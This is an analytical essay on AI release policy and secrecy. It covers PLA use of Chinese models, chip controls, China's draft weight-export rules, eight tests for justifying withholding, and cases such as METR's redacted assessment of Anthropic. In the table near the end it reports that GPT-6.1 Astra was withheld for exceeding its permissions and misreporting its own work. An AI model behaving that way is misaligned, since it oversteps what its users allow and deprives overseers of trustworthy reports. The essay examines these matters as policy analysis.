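By 2025 the PLA was asking mainly for Chinese models. Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, as Taipei Times (2025) reported. McFaul and Bresnick give details of several requests:

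| Date | What the PLA unit wanted | Model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A hacking training ground with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images | DeepSeek |

Other requests concerned propaganda and the control of groups of unmanned vehicles. All of these requests show what officers wanted, not what works. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged that the PLA was probably using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but it relied on the claims of a defence contractor with a commercial interest in making them.

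The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cites complaints from some Chinese military researchers about small tests, unreliable performance on poor networks and overly aggressive target selection.

The move from Llama to DeepSeek suggests that Meta could not have held the PLA back for long by withholding Llama. But the DeepSeek-70B in the May request was probably the version that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into a 70-billion-parameter Llama. If so, a military laboratory was still asking for a model built on American weights almost a year after the ChatBIT paper. The laboratory also asked for a Qwen model at the same time, so it had an alternative.

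### Amodei's case for controlling chips

In the July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei argued that the greatest danger is an authoritarian government with more powerful models than America's, which it could use to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the models are open. The most dangerous model might be "trained in secret" and given only to the PLA for drones and to China's security ministry for surveillance.

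Amodei therefore gave priority to restricting China's access to chips. He argued that China doesn't make enough of its own to build more powerful models than America's, so the United States should stop selling it advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and should crack down on smuggling. He expected this to help against criminals too, because the models Chinese developers published would be less powerful.

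The procurement records support part of this argument. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, rather than the government, build China's most capable models, and that the PLA then adopts them. Slowing the laboratories should therefore slow the PLA. The secretly trained military model is still hypothetical, although public tenders would be very unlikely to reveal it. Amodei also has a commercial interest in chip controls, since they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

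His argument concerned a ban on Chinese models, so it doesn't show that American developers can safely publish their best ones. Anyone who has a model's weights benefits from the computing used to train it, so a shortage of chips makes foreign weights more valuable to China. If an American company published a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, Chinese developers and the PLA would get a model from a training run five times larger than any of their own, and could run it on comparatively few chips. Publication would give China part of the benefit that American chip restrictions are meant to deny it.

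If China obtained the weights of the most advanced American model, it would gain only the months by which its own models were behind, and it might already have some of the same abilities through distillation. Even so, the case for withholding those weights gets stronger as chip controls get stricter.

### The influence that open models bring

Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that the United States is betting on control and China on diffusion, and that the country whose technology spreads furthest may shape the future of AI. He adds that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. He is wrong about some of them, because the operators whom Anthropic accused of distilling Claude were its customers under false names.

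Chinese models went from 1 per cent of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face and describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. If American companies publish nothing comparable, foreign developers who want weights of their own will build on Chinese ones.

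It is less clear how much power this gives China. Rakuten can keep using DeepSeek-V3 whatever the Chinese government decides, whereas foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June. China's leverage comes from being able to withhold its next model. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Homeland Security News Wire points out that an institution able to spread models could also ration them. A widely used Chinese model might also contain hidden faults, and War on the Rocks warns that the supply chain for AI software is very hard to audit.

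Withholding models does reduce American influence, but developers can avoid this without publishing their most dangerous models. Most start-ups want a cheap, capable model they can adapt, and few need one that can break into a defended network. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss while keeping stronger models closed. The case for releasing a model to gain influence is most persuasive when an equally capable Chinese model is already public, because an American release would then win users while adding little danger. It is weakest when the model is well ahead of everything available.

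### Whether weights resemble fissile material

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for AI non-proliferation in 2025. Great powers that distrust each other still share an interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and the three argued that the same is true of powerful AI. They wanted governments to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and make sure models have safeguards.

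Chips have been compared to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb. Weights are also like enriched uranium in that a thief who gets either one skips the hardest stage, which takes centrifuges years for uranium and chips months for weights. Weights and uranium differ in most other ways.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making more | High every time | High every time | Almost nothing after the first copy |
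| Whether the owner can notice a theft | Yes, by weighing what is left | Yes, by counting | Perhaps not, since the original is still there |
| Whether police can recover it | Yes | Yes | Not with any confidence |
| How long it lasts | Until someone uses it in a bomb | Some years | Indefinitely |

Controls on uranium or chips can leak and still be useful, because stolen uranium makes only so many bombs and smuggled chips provide only so much computing power. But a single stolen copy of a model's weights can supply everybody once somebody posts it online. Weights therefore need even stricter protection than uranium before a leak, but there is little point in trying to control them afterwards. Chip controls can also fail if the leaks are large enough. CSET, the Georgetown centre where McFaul and Bresnick work, warned in September 2026 that large-scale smuggling was undermining American controls.

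Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang didn't expect non-proliferation to restrain superpowers, so they proposed deterring them. Any state that tried to build a superintelligent AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles, which would risk nuclear war. This is a problem for withholding, because many of the defences that stop spies from copying the weights also stop saboteurs. On this reasoning, perfect security would make a laboratory safer from theft but increase the risk of a missile attack on it.

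### China's own release policy

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", The Wire China reported. Some observers took this as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi gave four views on AI, and that he followed the one on openness immediately with a call to "ensure security and controllability". Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years, and insist on both even when they conflict.

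Three months later the government proposed limits. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would require a licence to export the weights and private methods of any large model that meets one of three tests, which ChinaTalk describes:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is among the world's top ten on some recognised measure, such as overall performance or number of uses.

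No released Chinese model was thought to meet the training test, but four met the size test, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The third test is loose enough to cover almost any model the ministries want it to. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the draft would ban the export of some AI tools for writing malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure or core government systems. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, although in late November it was still unsettled which activities count.

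The Chinese draft is nearly the reverse of the American rule of January 2025, which covered closed weights and exempted published ones. Foreigners could freely use a hosted model, but exporting its weights could need permission. This is the safer approach, since only the release of weights is irreversible. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. ChinaTalk also describes the controls on leading models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property.

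So far, the government has let releases continue. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that both companies completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models within a week of the announcement.

Some Chinese companies have become more cautious anyway. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. Outsiders may be able to restore some of those abilities by retraining. But since criminals have been using Chinese models, restraint by Chinese companies could do more to stop these criminals than further withholding by American ones. That restraint doesn't deprive the PLA of anything, because an export control doesn't keep a Chinese model from the Chinese army.

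### How secrecy can feed a race

If both countries kept their best models secret, each would have to guess how far the other had got. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays published by RAND, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how dangerous this is. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge their rivals' abilities and intentions. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon may attack to prevent it.

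Secrecy doesn't always make a race worse, as a simple example shows. Suppose that rushing costs a government 30 units in expected accidents, while taking care costs it 100 units if its rival turns out to be close behind and nothing otherwise. With *q* as the chance that the rival is close, the government rushes if

$$100\,q > 30 \quad\text{or}\quad q > 0.3$$

If the rival is close 40 per cent of the time, a government that can see the rival's progress rushes 40 per cent of the time. A government that can't see it always rushes, because a 40 per cent chance is high enough to justify rushing. If the rival is close only 20 per cent of the time, a government that can see the rival's progress rushes 20 per cent of the time, and one that can't never rushes, because the chance is too low.

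Secrecy speeds up a race between governments when each already expects the other to be close behind. The United States and China are in this position, since most estimates put their AI models only months apart.

Kreps thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself the problem because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. More transparency without more speed would address both concerns, and open-weight models provide some of it. The British and American institutes could measure Kimi K3's hacking ability because Moonshot was offering the model to the public. If China stopped releasing its best models, American officials would know less about Chinese progress and might assume the worst. Either way, they would know nothing about a model trained in secret for the PLA.

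Governments have traditionally dealt with this kind of uncertainty by inspecting each other's weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes need distinctive buildings that others can observe, but a military model may be identical to a civilian one, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI visibly different, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. That might work for systems that a government is willing to acknowledge, but a government that wanted to keep a military model secret would leave off the watermark.

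A government can, however, withhold weights and still disclose how many chips its developers have, how large their training runs are and how their models performed on agreed tests. Its rival might not believe the figures, but large data centres are at least easier to inspect than files.

### The chip bills and the summits

In late 2026 the United States moved sharply towards the chip controls that Amodei wanted. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Operators already doing so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Congress was also preparing to add three bills to the annual defence act, as Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December:

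| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and limit remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Restrict chipmaking equipment further, after a period of negotiation with allies |

None of these measures was law yet, but Congress has passed the defence act every year for half a century. American industry groups opposed the tracking bill, arguing that it would make foreign buyers distrust American products, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia has said that the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips. The tenders that McFaul and Bresnick found show that PLA units wanted the chips, but don't establish that they bought any.

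The overseas rule may already be slowing Chinese developers. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a source who said the rule could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5, originally expected in November, into early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said losing all overseas computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. If the interval doubled to 12 months, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, putting it three months further behind even if each new model were as good as before.

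Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly affects the fine-tuning of existing models, while a shortage of computing power affects the training of new ones. If blocking distillation and limiting access to computing power both succeed, Chinese developers will take longer to match a withheld American model than the estimates from early 2026 suggest.

Huawei could undo some of this. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that China still struggles to supply enough computing power for training, but that Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether those systems can sustain long training runs. The PLA may need American chips less than the laboratories do, since the Jamestown Foundation reports that one of the PLA's larger AI suppliers already builds mainly on Huawei's processors.

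Talks between the two governments have produced much less. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. If an AI system attacked a hospital in one country, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Neither side would learn from it what models the other has. Amodei hopes for more, including safety tests that China would also carry out. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would suffer from them too.

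The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Even a signed promise would be hard to verify, because the same weights can be used to choose targets whether or not a person has to approve each strike.

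## Telling a safety measure from mere secrecy

When a developer withholds a design and says it does so for safety, outsiders can't check the claim by examining the design, and a company that only wanted to protect its profits would give the same explanation. Outsiders can still ask about the decision to withhold it, and the developer can answer most of their questions without revealing anything dangerous.

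### Eight tests

1. Who could do what harm? "Misuse" is too vague to check. "Criminals could break into hospitals that haven't updated their browsers" is specific enough to test.
2. Does the withheld part matter to that harm? A developer who worries about criminals, but publishes the weights and hides the training data, has hidden the wrong part.
3. How long will it be before the people in question 1 get an equivalent elsewhere? The answer should be a number of months, with reasons.
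4. What will anyone do with that time? Somebody should be repairing software, preparing defences or retraining the model.
5. Would a milder measure do? The developer should be able to explain why stages, vetted access or publishing only some parts would fail.
6. Has anyone independent seen what is withheld? An inspector counts for less if the developer chose them and can cut their findings.
7. When will the developer reconsider? It could name a date, or a condition such as most users having installed a repair.
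8. What did the decision cost the developer? Giving up a product launch is better evidence of sincerity than keeping a trade secret the company would have kept anyway.

Tests 1 to 5 roughly follow the premises of the argument for withholding, so a clear failure on any of them is a reason to doubt the decision even if the developer is sincere. Tests 6 to 8 concern whether to believe the developer. If the developer fails those, the decision may still be right, but outsiders have no good way of knowing.

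### Kerckhoffs's principle

Critics of secrecy often appeal to a rule from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not have to be kept secret, so that an army would suffer no harm if the enemy captured it. Only the key, a short piece of information that the sender and receiver agree on, has to stay secret.

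His reasons were practical. Many people use the same cipher, so the enemy will learn how it works sooner or later. An army can change a key in minutes, but to change the whole system it has to re-equip and retrain everyone. Later cryptographers added that if a published cipher survives years of attacks by experts, its users have some evidence that it is sound.

Model weights resemble a cryptographic key in some ways, but they are harder to replace after a leak and easier for others to match. Like a key, they are numbers in a file that can stay secret when the design is public, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A new key makes a leaked one useless for future messages, whereas a stolen model still works as well as ever after its developer trains another. A good key is also practically impossible to find independently. At a trillion guesses a second, finding a 128-bit key would take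 about 5 billion billion years on average. Rival developers can build a comparable model much faster, as Z.ai and Moonshot did when they matched GPT-5 in about eight months.

Weights are most like the message that a cipher protects, which Kerckhoffs never suggested publishing. A cipher and its key are valuable only because they protect something else, while the weights are the thing being protected. Weights do resemble the cipher's design more than its key in one respect, which is that they are expensive to replace.

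Kerckhoffs's principle applies much better to the systems that protect a model's weights than to the weights themselves, so it doesn't require a developer to publish the weights. A filter that works only while nobody knows how it works is weak, and so is a security system that depends on thieves not knowing where the servers are. Hiding such details can still slow an attacker down, and the principle doesn't forbid it, but relying on it is a mistake. A developer that withholds a model should therefore be able to explain what would protect people after a leak, and if nothing would, the developer is relying on secrecy alone.

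### The bird-flu papers

Biologists argued publicly about withholding research in 2011 and 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

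The American government, which had helped pay for the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It wanted the government to find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The board could only advise, but the authors and journals, who had the final decision on publishing, agreed to wait.

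In January 2012 leading flu researchers paused this kind of work, at first for 60 days and eventually for a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March to read revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June.

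The board changed its mind for several reasons. The revised papers made the danger look smaller than the first drafts had, and members had heard that the details could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody had found a workable way to share the details only with approved people, partly because of export and freedom-of-information laws. The government had also issued a new policy for overseeing such research.

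The review had faults. It began after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had designed the March meeting to produce the result it did. But the board had read everything it proposed to withhold, published its reasons, and reversed itself when the evidence changed. Few decisions about AI models have had a review like that. The dispute is also relevant to test 5, since the milder measure was sensible in principle but failed because nobody had set it up. A developer that promises to share a withheld design with approved researchers should already have a way to do so.

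### The evidence cut from METR's assessment

In November 2026 Anthropic withheld evidence about its research rather than a model. It had invited METR to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own work, which matters for safety because a sudden acceleration could produce dangerous abilities before anyone is ready for them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying internal records and interviewing staff. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

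METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to cut anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and identify which findings depended on the removed material. Some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

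Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Speeding them up is a specific and plausible harm. If a leading laboratory has doubled its pace, a list of the changes responsible would be very useful to the others.

However, people need the same information to judge the risk. METR found no bottleneck that seemed likely to prevent further progress over the next year, but thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic cut the analysis behind this finding. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group of experts might have read it differently. Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment, because the science of how people might lose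 control of AI has no settled methods. She works at METR but was writing for herself. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants agree on what the accounts should contain, but AI evaluators have no such agreement yet.

Anthropic's reason also doesn't explain why the public and private versions of its August risk report differed. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A competitor can't learn how to go faster from the words "plausibly more than two", so Anthropic could have published them safely. The wording mattered because the company had set itself an early-warning threshold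 for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR could spot the difference because it had read both versions, as it had before. Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what the company cut from the public version. American courts use a similar method when government agencies refuse to release documents. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), an agency has usually had to list what it is withholding and justify each item, and a judge can read the originals in private.

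On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons' business and science committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of the report. White (2026), who runs the company's British and Irish business, refused a week later. She wrote that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, saying her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety and asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

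Byrne has the better argument. His committee isn't building an AI model, so Anthropic's reason applies to it only if the report might leak. The company could let members read the report in a locked room without taking copies, which would reduce that risk a good deal. thezvi was willing to accept the redactions in exchange for getting any report at all, but suggested Congress use its legal powers to demand the full one.

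In mid-October, while this assessment was still under way, Anthropic agreed to better terms for separate, continuing work by METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it still chooses who inspects it. It can require narrowly defined cuts, but METR may dispute those in public.

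### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they did not name the algorithms.

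Withholding is easier to defend here than in METR's case, because the harm is specific and publishing the methods now would help attackers much more than defenders. The methods are exactly what an attacker would need. Defenders mostly don't need them, because the remedy is already public. They can replace the old cryptography with newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and don't share its weaknesses. Software flaws are different, because a programmer can't repair one without knowing where it is.

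Defenders might still want to know which algorithms are affected so that they could replace those first. The companies' silence on this is more debatable, although naming an algorithm would also show attackers where to look. The announcement already helps attackers somewhat, because they now know there is something to find.

Anthropic's earlier behaviour supports the safety explanation. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. A company that hoarded its methods would have kept these attacks secret too, though publishing them brought Anthropic some prestige.

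The delay may be short. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, and they acknowledge that laboratories outside America are also doing research. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, about seven months after the announcement, rather than over several years. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about three to ten months, so the companies may finish only just in time, and many slower organisations probably won't finish in time. Delay also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, if the weaknesses allow them to be decrypted later.

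Outsiders have at least partly examined the claim. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The American agency most involved, the National Security Agency (NSA), is not an ideal judge of how long to keep the secret, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. So far it has urged a faster switch to the new standards, as an agency focused on defense would.

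Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend this research. The companies appear to be continuing, on the grounds that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. That is probably true, but each new discovery is another secret that somebody could steal. The statement also gives no date or condition for publishing the methods. The companies could have promised to publish them once banks and governments had replaced the affected algorithms.

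### Applying the tests

The table covers these two cases and the three models from the chapter on release. "Unknown" means the developer has not made the answer public.

| Test | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra | METR's evidence | Cryptography methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific harm | Partly: fake news and propaganda | Yes: attacks on unrepaired software | Yes: exceeding permissions, misreporting work | Yes: other developers speeding up | Yes: attacks on cryptography in use |
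| Withheld part matters | Weak evidence | Strong evidence, with outside tests | OpenAI's word, without error rates | Plausible, but only METR can judge | Yes, and Britain confirmed the discovery |
| Realistic delay | Six months until two graduates made a copy | Weeks or months against rivals, longer against open models | Mostly irrelevant, since the fault is in the model | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps months |
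| Use of the delay | Some research on misuse | Many repairs, but slow in open-source software | Investigation and further training planned | Unknown | Faster switch to new standards |
| Nothing milder would do | OpenAI chose a milder measure, staged release | Anthropic chose a milder measure, vetted access | Probably true | No: confidential reading is possible | Probably true of the methods, less clear for the algorithms' names |
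| Outside inspection | Some, by academics | Yes | Unknown | Yes, but METR can't publish what it saw | Yes, by governments |
| Date or condition for review | Yes, in stages | Yes: adequate safeguards | Unknown | None, though Anthropic is still weighing the trade-off | None given |
| Cost to the developer | Small | Lost sales, offset by publicity | A planned product launch | Little, since the cuts protect its lead | Probably small |

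The rows don't carry equal weight, so counting the passes would be a mistake. GPT-2 does fairly well on procedure, but the evidence of danger was thin, and the delay lasted only slightly longer than it took students to replicate the model. OpenAI has published less evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra than Anthropic did about Mythos Preview, but holding back a model that misreports its own work needs less justification, because the case for doing so doesn't depend on predicting how criminals would use it.

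Developers do worst at setting a date for review, though this would take them almost no effort. Where nobody can predict a date, a condition that triggers the review would be enough.

### When both reasons are true

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in late 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound and growing fast, while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. Announcing that a model is too powerful for general release could conceivably help with both audiences.

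Anthropic openly gives two reasons for withholding details. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the cuts to METR's report by saying the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons justify keeping the details from the same people, because anyone who could use the roadmap to build dangerous AI sooner is also a competitor.

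The motives are easier to tell apart when safety and profit would exclude different people. Anthropic feared that hackers would use Mythos Preview, and it gave the model to Google, a competitor but not a likely hacker. That fits a safety motive, although Google was also going to sell access to the model. Anthropic refused Parliament, which is neither a competitor nor a likely builder of dangerous AI. That refusal fits a commercial motive better, or simply great caution about leaks.

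The cost of a decision gives similar evidence, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Let *s* be the chance, before the decision, that a developer puts safety first. If such a developer would withhold the design with probability *a*, and one that puts profit first would do so with probability *b*, the chance after it has withheld the design is

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* is 50 per cent and *a* is 90 per cent. If withholding is also good for business, *b* might be 80 per cent, and the answer is 53 per cent, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the decision. If withholding means cancelling a profitable launch, *b* might be 10 per cent, and the answer rises to 90 per cent. But outsiders can easily misjudge *b*. For example, OpenAI gave up an October launch when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but releasing a faulty model might have cost it more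 in lawsuits and lost customers.

A good safety reason for withholding a method still holds when the developer also profits from secrecy. For example, a developer should withhold a method if publishing it would help someone attack a bank. The profit motive matters more to how much the developer withholds and for how long, because a company that profits from secrecy will be tempted to hide the harmless parts along with the dangerous ones, and to keep hiding them after the danger has passed. An inspector who has read everything can ask of each omission whether a developer with nothing to sell would still have made it.
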